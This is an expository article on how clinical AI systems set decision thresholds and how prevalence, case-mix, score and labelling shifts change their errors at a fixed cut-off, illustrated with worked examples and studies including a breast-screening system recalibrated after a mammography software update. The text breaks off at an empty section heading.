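# Distribution shift and decision thresholds in clinical AI

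## What a decision threshold does in clinical AI

Clinical AI systems help clinicians detect disease, predict deterioration, and write or check medical records. Most compute a score for each case, such as an estimated risk, and act when the score passes a fixed cut-off, called the decision threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold on a validation cohort, a set of patients or documents that they kept out of training and whose true condition they know. The system then applies the threshold to a different group, the target population.

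COMPOSER-LLM, which warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), runs in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. Every hour it computes a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Above 0.75, it alerts a nurse. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model first searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis ranks among the five likeliest diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Below 0.5, it sends no alert. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, compared it with an older version that had no language model and a single threshold of 0.6. Both caught about 72% of sepsis cases among 1,746 past emergency visits,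 but 52.9% of the new version's alerts were correct, against 22.6% of the older one's. In a 20-bed unit, that means about one false alarm every six hours instead of one every 80 minutes. Six weeks of live use in 2024 gave similar figures, and sepsis was about as common among those patients as before (18.4% against 16.6%).

The 0.5 cut-off in this system determines whether it gathers more evidence. Other language-model systems use thresholds for other actions. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model rates how well the patient's record supports each sentence of a draft summary, and sentences rated below a threshold get a red flag for the clinician to check. On 46 documents annotated by clinicians, the flags covered 88% of the unsupported sentences the clinicians had found. A threshold can also determine which answers a system gives by itself and which it defers to a person or a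 stronger model. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral cut-offs between 0.70 and 0.90 on 8,742 medical questions.

### Measuring the errors

Every threshold produces two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. Both can be counted for ADNEX, a conventional risk model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied it to 894 women at a threshold of 10%.

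| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Score below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The standard measures all come from these women and their scores.

| Measure | Definition | Value for ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of malignant tumours at or above the threshold | 414 / 434 = 95.4% |
| Specificity | Share of benign tumours below the threshold | 296 / 460 = 64.3% |
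| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of high scores that belong to malignant tumours | 414 / 578 = 71.6% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of low scores that belong to benign tumours | 296 / 316 = 93.7% |
| AUROC (discrimination) | Chance that a random malignant tumour scores above a random benign one | 0.91, over 434 × 460 pairs |
| Calibration, overall | Observed cancers divided by the number the scores predict | 434 / about 353 = 1.23 |

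Sensitivity and specificity make up the operating point. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The two predictive values, which matter most to a clinician who has just received an alert, depend on both the operating point and how common the condition is.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold and the model would never recommend advanced surgery. A system can therefore keep its AUROC while its errors at a fixed threshold change completely. Dividing the scores would also destroy calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. ADNEX was not perfectly calibrated on these women, with 23% more cancers than its scores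 predicted.

Confusing how well patients are ranked by risk with where the decision threshold is set leads to wrong comparisons between machines and people. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a study of a dangerous complication of brain haemorrhage, a language model gave false reassurance less often than intensive-care specialists did. The paper attributes this to the model's more cautious threshold. The model put fewer patients in the low-risk group, whether or not they developed the complication, so it also raised more needless concern, and it ranked patients no better than the specialists did.

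### Choosing the cut-off

One common method is to fix an error rate in advance and choose the best threshold that meets it. For rare diseases, *CardioLoom* (2026) considered only thresholds that gave its electrocardiogram model at least 99% specificity on the validation set, and chose the most sensitive of them. It then used that threshold unchanged on its internal test set. The target can also be a predictive value. *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* aimed for a positive predictive value of about 30%, assuming that 20% of patients had undiagnosed cognitive impairment. This required thresholds of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.28 for three ways of processing the same audio. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity" because, depending on specificity and prevalence, such minimums can require very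 different thresholds, some of them hard to justify by the consequences for patients.

Many developers instead choose the threshold that maximises a summary statistic, such as Youden's index or F1. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0.60 for ADNEX at 10%). F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity (0.82). Both are easy to maximise on a validation cohort, but each builds in an unstated judgement about which results matter. Youden's index gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which is seldom right when one error is a missed cancer and the other an unnecessary operation. F1 leaves out true negatives, the people the system correctly did not flag. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria for a sound measure, and only F1 failed both.

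A clinic's capacity can also determine the threshold, since staff can respond to only so many alerts. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an emergency-department alert that finds patients for a treatment trial. Its developers considered the expected number of alerts per shift and gave up some sensitivity to keep false alarms rare. Separate rules, such as one for patients who had received the overdose drug naloxone before arrival, were meant to catch people the model missed. A 2026 review of delirium models, *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, warns that a threshold from Youden's index may not fit what a hospital can do for the patients flagged.

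Decision theory starts from the harms. Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition, C_FP the harm of acting on someone who does not have it, and C_FN the harm of failing to act on someone who does. Acting then carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting p × C_FN. The two are equal at

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above p* acting is the better choice. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, p* is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, the ADNEX threshold. A surgeon who uses it accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from several countries whom the ADNEX researchers consulted put the reasonable range anywhere from 5% to 40%. That spread supports the point of Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial, that thresholds reflect values and that the customary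 cut-off of 0.5 rarely matches a real clinical trade-off.

The harm rule is the best justified of these methods, but it also places the strictest requirement on the score. It holds only if a score of 10% means a 10% chance of disease. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women, so some patients with a true risk above 10% scored below the threshold. When Van Calster and colleagues searched the same data for the threshold that minimised harm at the same nine-to-one ratio, they found 6%. They also computed net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by p* / (1 − p*), divided by the number of patients. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery, a narrow margin for a model with an AUROC of 0.91. Poor calibration near the threshold can eliminate such a margin and leave patients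 worse off than if nobody had used the model.

### Where a language model's score comes from

ADNEX outputs a probability by design. A language model outputs text, and developers have to derive the score from it.

The most direct source of a score is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. For yes-or-no questions, *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A model that gives the more likely answer is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, even if nobody chose it. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, was asked whether chest radiographs were free of any finding. At 0.5 it answered "no" to every image, missing all the normal ones, although its AUROC was 0.921. A threshold of 0.005, chosen on validation images,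 raised sensitivity for normal radiographs to 94.5%, with a specificity of 69.6%. For pacemakers, tubes and other support devices, the model answered "yes" too often at 0.5, and the better threshold was 0.899. Any system that reads a note and replies yes or no has the same implicit threshold, including the MedGemma model in *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (2025), which was asked whether a patient should have an HIV test.

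Longer answers make word probabilities harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model produced in five fragments. The model gave the first fragment a very low probability, but each later fragment was almost certain given the ones before it, so the average was 0.754, high enough to look confident.

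Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any commercial model because it needs no access to internal probabilities, but *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that the numbers are poorly calibrated without further training. On chest radiographs from CheXpert, Wienholt and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.743 for stated probabilities, against 0.819 for their yes/no score. Outside medicine, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that stated numbers were the best calibrated of three confidence measures when models graded answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.166 for stated numbers, 0.229 for repeated sampling and 0.235 for word probabilities. The two results are compatible because AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration.

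Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree. Its weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Ren and colleagues explain that, for a patient with only a fever, a model may answer "flu" almost every time because flu is so common in its training data, and the agreement looks like certainty.

Finally, a second model can act as judge. The judge in CARE rates each sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The system scores these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and averages them. The average can take only eleven values, so many different thresholds have the same effect.

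These sources are not interchangeable, even within one model. Du and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each candidate answer instead of text. When Jev chose among all the options at once, a cut-off of 0.90 kept 40–42% of its answers, and about 80% of those were correct. When it judged each option separately and the researchers rescaled the results to sum to one, the same cut-off kept 19–25%, of which 90–97% were correct. Under the first method, one version of Jev gave 1,819 answers a probability of exactly one, and 102 of them were wrong, so no threshold could have removed those errors without rejecting every answer. D3-27B, an openly available rival, did worse with the second method than with the first when the researchers kept equal numbers of answers.

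The best threshold also varies with the material. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 8B rated articles for inclusion in three medical literature reviews, and the best thresholds on its ratings were 65, 97 and 55.

### When the patients differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit or tune a system and the data it receives in use. In a prevalence shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but patients with it look the same as before, as do patients without it. In a case-mix shift, the kinds of patients change, for example towards milder or less typical disease. In a difficulty shift, the cases become harder for the system, and its accuracy falls. New equipment, diagnostic criteria and note-writing habits can also cause shifts, and several shifts often occur at once.

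In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a language model read admission notes to find patients who had recently lived in a long-term care facility, first at the University of Maryland's hospitals and then, with the same prompt, at Johns Hopkins. Sensitivity was 97% at Maryland and 96% at Johns Hopkins, and specificity fell from 98% to 93%. But PPV fell from 78% to 40%, so most of the patients the model identified at Johns Hopkins had not recently lived in such a facility. Recent residents were also rarer at Johns Hopkins (4.5% of patients, compared with 7.5% at Maryland), which lowers PPV further. A hospital that adopts a threshold from elsewhere needs to know when the validation cohort's error rates will hold for its own patients, and what it can do when they won't.

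## How a change of patients alters error rates at a fixed threshold

PPV fell between Maryland and Johns Hopkins because both prevalence and specificity dropped. Based on the published rates, PPV would have been about 70% if only prevalence had dropped and about 53% if only specificity had dropped, so the extra false alarms lowered PPV more than the lower prevalence did. The published rates aren't enough to tell why the same prompt produced more false alarms at Johns Hopkins, since changes in patients, notes or labels could each have caused them. With an invented population, we can change one thing at a time and see which rates change.

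### One threshold, four populations

Suppose a system scores patients for some condition. In each group, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for patients without the condition and 2 for patients with it. The developers want a sensitivity of 0.90, so they set the threshold at 0.718, because 90% of patients with the condition score above that. Of the patients without it, 76.4% score below the threshold, so the specificity is 0.764. The AUROC is 0.92. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at this threshold in the validation cohort, where 10% have the condition, and in three altered populations.

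| Population | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Missed cases | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation cohort | 0.90 | 0.764 | 0.92 | 10 | 213 | 0.30 |
| Only 2% have the condition | 0.90 | 0.764 | 0.92 | 2 | 232 | 0.07 |
| Harder cases: mean score 1 instead of 2 | 0.61 | 0.764 | 0.76 | 39 | 213 | 0.22 |
| Every score 0.5 higher | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4 | 372 | 0.21 |

### When the condition becomes rarer

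A pure prevalence shift cannot change sensitivity or specificity, because each is a proportion within one group, patients with the condition or patients without it, and only the sizes of the groups change. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, there are 20 patients to find in every 1,000 instead of 100, and the alerts include 18 correct ones and 232 false ones. The share of alerts that a nurse finds justified falls from three in ten to one in fourteen.

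The meaning of each score changes as well. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is easiest to write in odds, the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. If p is a calibrated probability at the old prevalence π₀, then at a new prevalence π₁

new odds = p / (1 − p) × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. The formula works because the odds after seeing a score are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among patients with the condition than among those without. If patients in both groups look the same as before, the likelihood ratio stays put and only the starting odds need replacing. Going from 10% to 2% multiplies all odds by 9/49, or about 0.18. A patient at 50% drops to 16%, and a patient exactly at the threshold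 of 0.718 drops from 5.9% to 1.1%.

The correction keeps all patients in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC, but it does change the best score threshold. At 10% prevalence, acting at a predicted risk of 5.9% fits a judgement that a missed case is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital with 2% prevalence and the same judgement should also act at 5.9%, which now corresponds to a score of 1.565. Sensitivity there is only 0.67, but alerts fall from 250 to 71 per 1,000 patients. Keeping the old score threshold would preserve the operating point, but it would be the wrong choice because the total harm per 1,000 patients would equal about 264 false alarms, compared with about 164 at the new threshold.

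This problem can arise even if the new hospital is no different from the old one. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a 2021 review, a more frequent cause is training data with too many positive cases, which developers produce by recruiting patients and healthy controls separately or by resampling to balance a rare class. A score of 50% that is correct in a balanced dataset corresponds to a 10% chance of being positive among real patients with a prevalence of 10%. The review also notes that correcting for this excess may matter little when positive and negative cases are well separated.

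The correction does not remove errors in the original probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the odds formula and shows that an error measured in log-odds has the same size before and after. Suppose a model gives 20% to patients whose true risk is 10%. After prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the corrected estimate is 4.4% and the true risk is 2.0%. The gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to about two, but the estimate is still more than double the true risk, and decisions for these patients would still be wrong at any threshold between the two figures.

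The formula needs the old prevalence, which is a difficulty for language models. For a conventional classifier, the old prevalence is the share of positive cases in its training data, but a general language model that answers a yes-or-no question has no such figure. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) substitutes an implicit prevalence, the one that would make the model's own probabilities consistent with each other. In simulations with deliberately distorted probabilities, the resulting estimates of the new prevalence got worse as calibration did, especially for underconfident models, but remained much better than no correction. Rescaling leaves a probability of zero at zero for any prevalence, and Jev, the model that returns probabilities for candidate answers, sometimes assigned zero to the correct answer. The new prevalence is also unknown at first,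 though a hospital can sometimes estimate it without labels.

### When the cases become harder

In the third row of the table, patients with the condition have milder or less typical disease, and their scores lie closer to everybody else's. The system now misses 39 of every 100 patients with the condition instead of 10. Here AUROC does fall, from 0.92 to 0.76, because the system ranks patients less accurately. No threshold restores both of the original error rates. To catch 90% of patients with the condition again, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to −0.282, and false alarms would rise from 213 to 550 per 1,000 patients.

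Medical researchers encountered this problem long before machine learning. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein examined why so many diagnostic tests that first seemed promising had proved worthless. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, they reviewed a series of investigations and found that researchers had often evaluated tests in too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which could make the tests look more accurate than they were. Later authors called this spectrum bias or the spectrum effect.

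*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports the sensitivity of the urine dipstick in 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Clinicians first wrote down how likely they thought a urinary infection was in each patient, and technicians who did not know these estimates then ran the dipstick test and the culture. Sensitivity was 0.92 among the 107 patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, who had many characteristic symptoms, and 0.56 among the other 259. The second figure is very uncertain because few of those patients had an infection, but the dipstick's sensitivity evidently was not fixed, even though the same colour change counted as positive in both groups.

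Error rates at a fixed threshold depend partly on how many patients are near it. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, but glucose is continuous and every measurement contains some error. A person with a true value of 7.1 can easily test below the threshold, while a person at 12 almost never will. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated populations of this kind. When they shifted the whole population towards health, lowering prevalence, sensitivity decreased and specificity increased, each by up to about 30%. The shape of the distribution mattered as much as the prevalence. With 20% diseased, a single bell curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, whereas two well-separated groups gave 98% and 99%. Researchers create the second shape when they take patients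 from a hospital and healthy controls from the community.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a family doctor with a hypothetical test for bacterial throat and nose infections. One published study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. At the 10% prevalence the doctor expects, a positive result would then mean a 78% chance of bacterial infection. A second study, in the general population, found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore be far too confident, even after adjusting for prevalence as the textbooks recommend. The odds formula has the same weakness because it assumes that the likelihood ratios stay the same. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio of an alert falls from 3.8 to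 2.6 when the cases become harder.

In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call variation in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients a spectrum effect. They call it a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios vary too, because the probability after the test is then wrong. Among 1,781 women who had a cervical smear, sensitivity or specificity varied with age, the study setting and the human papillomavirus test, but the likelihood ratios did not vary with age.

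Specificity depends on the patients without the disease. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* attributes variation in specificity to these patients' other diagnoses and illnesses, and variation in sensitivity mainly to the severity of the disease. A sepsis alert is more likely to give false alarms on a ward full of patients with other causes of fever and fast heartbeat than on a ward of people waiting for knee operations.

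Populations that differ in prevalence usually differ in other ways too. Across 6,909 diagnostic studies in Cochrane reviews, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the studies with the highest prevalence as in those with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a person without the disease were only about half as high. Maryland and Johns Hopkins do not fit this pattern. Recent care-home residents were rarer at Johns Hopkins, but specificity there was lower, not higher. Differences in notes or record-keeping are more likely explanations than a milder mix of patients.

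### When the scores move

The last row of the table keeps the same patients and adds 0.5 to every score, as might happen if a hospital starts writing longer notes and a model scores each one slightly higher. Specificity falls from 0.764 to 0.59, and false alarms rise by three-quarters. If the scores had moved down by 0.5 instead, sensitivity would have fallen to 0.78. The AUROC stays at 0.92 in both cases, just as it would for ADNEX if every score were divided by 100. A stable AUROC is therefore no evidence that the operating point has held. This kind of shift is also the easiest to repair, since raising the threshold by 0.5, to 1.218, restores both rates exactly.

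Shifts of this kind have occurred in hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a chest X-ray model's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, while its AUROC stayed above 0.82.

A language model's predictions at a fixed threshold can shift even when the patients stay the same. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, discharge summaries of patients with eleven kinds of cancer and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. The score was the probability the model assigned to the answer that meant death, and the threshold was 0.5. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording of the question and for 36% of the same patients with another. About 16% died. The second wording nearly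 halved the number of predicted deaths but improved the ranking of patients only modestly, raising the average AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect. When Zhan and colleagues showed the model five earlier patients with their outcomes, it predicted death for about 18% of patients, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.8%. This gain was not good evidence that the model had learned from the examples, because the AUROC fell and five random patients raised accuracy as much as five similar ones. The researchers then used the second wording without examples and fitted one threshold per cancer on separate patients. Accuracy rose to 86.5% and was higher than with examples in all eleven cancers.

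However, accuracy was a poor target for that threshold. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time, and the fitted thresholds predicted death for only 8.9% of patients, so the model must have missed at least 40% of the deaths. The experiment is good evidence that prompts change the model's scores, but it gives no evidence that 86.5% accuracy would be good enough for a cancer ward.

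### When the labels mean something else

So far the example has assumed that everyone agrees on who has the condition. In practice, hospitals determine this from diagnosis codes, laboratory reports or a clinician's review, and these differ between sites. Suppose that in the validation cohort of the worked example, 5% of the 900 patients without the condition are coded as having it by mistake, which brings the number of coded patients to 145. The system flags 90 of the 100 true cases and about 11 of the 45 wrongly coded patients, so its measured sensitivity falls from 0.9 to about 0.7, even though the system, the patients and the alerts have not changed. If the hospital responded by lowering the threshold, it would add false alarms without correcting its records.

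A dementia code, for example, may follow brain imaging and a specialist's assessment at a teaching hospital, or a hurried visit to a rural emergency department. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), by a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared hospital claims from 2016 to 2018 across more than 3,000 US counties. Codes for unspecified dementia appeared in over 75% of dementia admissions, and patients who first had a specific code, such as Alzheimer's disease, often had a vaguer one at later admissions. Coding differed more from the national pattern in counties with more rural, poorer, Black or Hispanic patients with dementia.

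The group's remedy rates the quality of each patient's record and raises or lowers the predicted risk accordingly. Developers need labelled cases to set the strength of the adjustment for each disease, but they don't need new ones at each site. The remedy improved results for six conditions, but the tests used synthetic records. At a fixed threshold, it can also suppress alerts for patients with poor records. With the strength that worked best for dementia, a record 20% below the reference quality halves the predicted risk, so a patient at 0.60 drops to 0.30 and may no longer trigger an alert. Poor documentation makes a patient's risk less certain, but the remedy treats it as a sign of lower risk. Based on MGH's own findings on coding, many of the patients affected will be in communities with less access to specialists.

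Labels based on laboratory results also depend on choices. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) predicted antibiotic resistance from the records of four US medical centres. The researchers counted intermediate results as resistant, since a doctor could not rely on the standard dose. Laboratories had not tested every combination of bacterium and antibiotic, so the researchers inferred 7.1% of the labels at one centre and 21.4% at another from related results. A site that treated intermediate results as susceptible, or inferred fewer labels, would measure different error rates for the same predictions.

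Many patients have no label because doctors order a confirmatory test for only some of them, so a validation cohort of tested patients leaves out those whom nobody suspected of having the disease. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to estimate a model's error in a new population when labels are missing in this way and the mix of patients also changes. The method gives more weight to labelled patients who resemble the new population and to those whom doctors were unlikely to test. On intensive-care records, it came closer to the true error than methods that dealt with only one of the two problems. It assumes that the recorded data capture everything that influenced the decision to test, which cannot be checked from the data. The assumption fails when, for example, a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell but does not record that reason.

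### When nothing has changed except the sample

A threshold usually performs worse on new patients than on the cohort from which the developers chose it, even if the new patients come from the same population. Suppose the validation cohort contains ten patients with the condition and the developers take the highest threshold that catches nine of them. That threshold equals the second-lowest of the ten scores. The ten scores divide the scale into eleven gaps, and the next patient with the condition is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the gaps lie below the threshold, so the expected sensitivity is 9/11, or 82%, although the developers measured 90%. If the cohort contains 100 patients with the condition and the developers again choose a threshold that catches 90% of them, the expected sensitivity is 89%.

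Searching for a "best" cut-off makes this worse, because it favours whichever threshold performed well by chance in that sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, covering 44,503 people, and treated the pool as the whole population. The cut-off with the highest Youden index in that population was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample.

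| Participants in each study | Range of "best" cut-offs | Studies that found 8 | Sensitivity overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average sensitivity and specificity matched the population values at every sample size, so the bias had come from selecting the cut-off using the same data. The original studies had a median of 194 participants and 28 people with depression, so their recommended cut-offs, which ranged from 3 to 18, probably reflect chance as well as differences between patients. Both may also explain why a hospital finds a different best threshold from the published one.

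The remedy is to choose the threshold on one group of patients and measure its errors on another. ARMD-Predict reports a threshold with a 95% positive predictive value that would have identified 55% of certain patients as suitable for a narrower antibiotic, but its developers chose and tested the threshold on the same observations. They call it exploratory and say it needs independent validation before clinical use.

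### Adding up the errors

These effects can occur together, and a hospital that sees more errors than it expected needs to know which one to blame. Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, sets an upper limit on the risk at a new site and divides it into four parts. Risk here means the average cost of errors, with a chosen cost for each missed case and each false alarm. With high probability,

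risk at the new site ≤ validation risk + sampling term + shift term + instability term

The validation risk is the average loss measured at the chosen threshold. The sampling term accounts for the limited number of validation patients and shrinks as one over the square root of that number. A thousand image tiles from one person's biopsy count as one patient. If the formula's unspecified constant were 1, the term at 90% confidence would be 0.17 for 100 patients and 0.055 for 1,000.

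The shift term compares the two sites at the threshold itself. Let c₁ be the cost of a missed case and c₀ that of a false alarm, and let π be the prevalence at the original site. Then

shift = (c₁ + c₀) × change in prevalence + c₁ × π × change in sensitivity + c₀ × (1 − π) × change in specificity

where every change is a size without a sign. Differences between the sites far from the threshold do not enter. The instability term measures how much the risk at the original site could rise if the developers had picked a slightly different threshold, which happens when the curve of risk against threshold is steep.

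If both errors have a loss of 1, the risk is the share of patients the system misclassifies, so the worked example can show how tight the shift term is.

| Change from the validation cohort | Errors per 1,000 patients | Actual rise | Shift term, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevalence 2% instead of 10% | 234 | 11 | 160 |
| Harder cases | 252 | 29 | 29 |
| Every score 0.5 higher | 376 | 153 | 166 |

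The shift term is exact for harder cases. It is slightly too large for the higher scores, because it counts the improvement in sensitivity as a harm. It is almost fifteen times too large for the change in prevalence, because it allows for the worst possible combination of errors. A hospital that ranked its problems by these terms would treat the change in prevalence and the higher scores as almost equally serious, although the change in prevalence adds 11 errors per 1,000 patients and the higher scores add 153.

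The hospital also needs its own labelled patients to calculate the changes in sensitivity and specificity, and with them it could count its errors directly. Unlike a direct count, the breakdown gives the reason for the errors, which determines the remedy. The instability term is the only new part that developers can act on, and the limit on risk holds without it. Debeaupuis includes it to steer developers away from thresholds on a steep part of the curve. On slides of lymph nodes from patients with and without cancer spread, a penalty for instability lowered the risk at the second site from 0.125 to 0.096, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.012. The penalty also helped on electrocardiograms, but those came from 92 patients in a single database, split into two groups for the experiment. Debeaupuis acknowledges that no choice of threshold can repair a shift that changes the ranking of patients.

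### Why clinical models fail to transport

Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall saw the same failure across three sites and attributed it to differences in how often a given disease produced a given symptom. A decade later the physician Alvan Feinstein called probabilistic diagnosis itself flawed, because prevalence, the accuracy of observations and even the definitions of findings varied between places. Later models can use far subtler patterns, including some that exist in only one hospital, so it is reasonable to expect them to perform poorly at other hospitals even if their developers make no mistakes.

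Some causes are within the developers' control. A model may fit chance patterns in its training sample, or learn from information that will not be available when clinicians use it. It may also predict something other than what its users need to know. A pneumonia model from 1997 estimated the chance of dying under usual hospital care, and its developers hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home. Patients with asthma had a low predicted risk because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. If clinicians had used a low-risk threshold to decide whom to send home, they would have sent home the people who most needed that care.

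Other causes of shift are inherent to medicine. Diet, genes, medicines and other causes of a disease vary between populations, so its prevalence and typical form vary too. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order, when they order them, which machines they use, and what they record. Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so even the presence of a result carries information, and its meaning depends on local habits. A model uses both these habits and signs of disease, and cannot distinguish between them. Removing everything that varies between sites would remove much of what the model needs, since local practice shapes nearly every entry in a record.

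One way round this is to split the model in two. A process model, which each hospital trains on its own data, turns local records into estimates of the patient's actual condition. A disease model shared by all hospitals then makes the prediction from those estimates. De Fauw and colleagues did something similar for eye scans. Their system made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions on its original scanner and 46% on another type. After they retrained the part that identified the layers of the retina and left the diagnostic part unchanged, the error rate on the new scanner fell to 3%.

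The worked example supports part of this argument. In it, a local habit of writing longer notes, unrelated to disease, raises every score. A process model that removed this effect would restore the original error rates, but so would adding 0.5 to the threshold, which takes almost no effort. Splitting the model is worthwhile when local habits affect some patients' scores more than others, because the model then ranks patients less accurately and no single threshold can correct that. Failure can also occur without a difference between sites, as when the developers with ten positive cases lost eight points of sensitivity within a single population.

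The argument is weakest for the harder cases, which score lower because mild disease resembles health. Accounting perfectly for local record-keeping would still leave the AUROC at 0.76. A hospital with these cases needs a better model or more information about each patient, because moving the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms.

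## Thresholds moved to new hospitals, machines and years

The most direct way to test whether a threshold transfers is to apply it unchanged to patient data from another hospital, machine or year and count the errors. The clearest such measurements come from systems that read medical images and from risk models that use structured data.

### New machines and new software

Mia, a commercial breast-screening system, gives each set of mammograms a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests when the score reaches a threshold, which its vendor had set at 0.1117. In an early test of whether such thresholds transfer, researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia on 55,916 routine screening examinations done in Scotland between 2016 and 2019, and used 45,444 of them to compare thresholds. At the vendor's threshold, Mia would have recommended recalling 48.3% of these women, whereas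 the first human reader had recalled 5.4%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. Its training images included some from the manufacturer of the Scottish machines, but nobody had evaluated it on that model.

The vendor then fitted a local threshold of 0.2938 on some of the Scottish data. Mia's recall rates still jumped, on a different date for each of four machines. From the image files, the researchers found that the machines' software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 on those dates, while Mia itself had not changed. Mia's monthly recall rates rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version to between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one, while the first reader's rates stayed below 8% throughout. This closely resembles the last row of the worked example, in which the same patients receive higher scores, and the remedy was similar. The vendor set one threshold for each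 software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319, and the recall rate fell to 13.0%.

The lower recall rate reduced sensitivity somewhat. At the new thresholds, Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 298 at the original threshold. Needless recalls would have fallen from 21,631 to 5,619, or by about 760 for each extra cancer missed. The comparison with human readers slightly favors the readers, because the screening service had already detected all 303 cancers. At the new thresholds, Mia would also have recalled 47 of another 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

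### Thresholds close to certainty

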